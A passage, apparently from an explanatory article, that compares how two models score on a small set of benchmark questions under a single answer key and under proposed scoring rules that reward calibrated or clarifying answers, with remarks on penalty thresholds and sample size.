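Model A beats model B 4 points to 2 under the single key, but it does no better on any question under the proposed rules. Model B scores only 0.16 on the urn question, but no answer has a higher expected score. Its answer of "I don't know" about the dog matches the single key but gets no credit under the proposed rules, because it doesn't ask for the dog's weight.

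The third question would soon need a new answer key. The stored "Yes" is still right, but "The problem is open" has been a wrong answer since Alpöge released the computer-checked proof on 20 November 2026. At the next review, the benchmark's makers would have to replace the question or treat it as one with a known answer.

Adding the last two columns of model scores would give −7.87 for A and 2.83 for B, but most of that gap comes from the choice of penalty. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses only 1 point and A's total rises to −1.87. A still ranks below B, but the order could change with other responses. A real benchmark would also need many more questions of each kind. Even with 100 questions of one kind, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about five percentage points.
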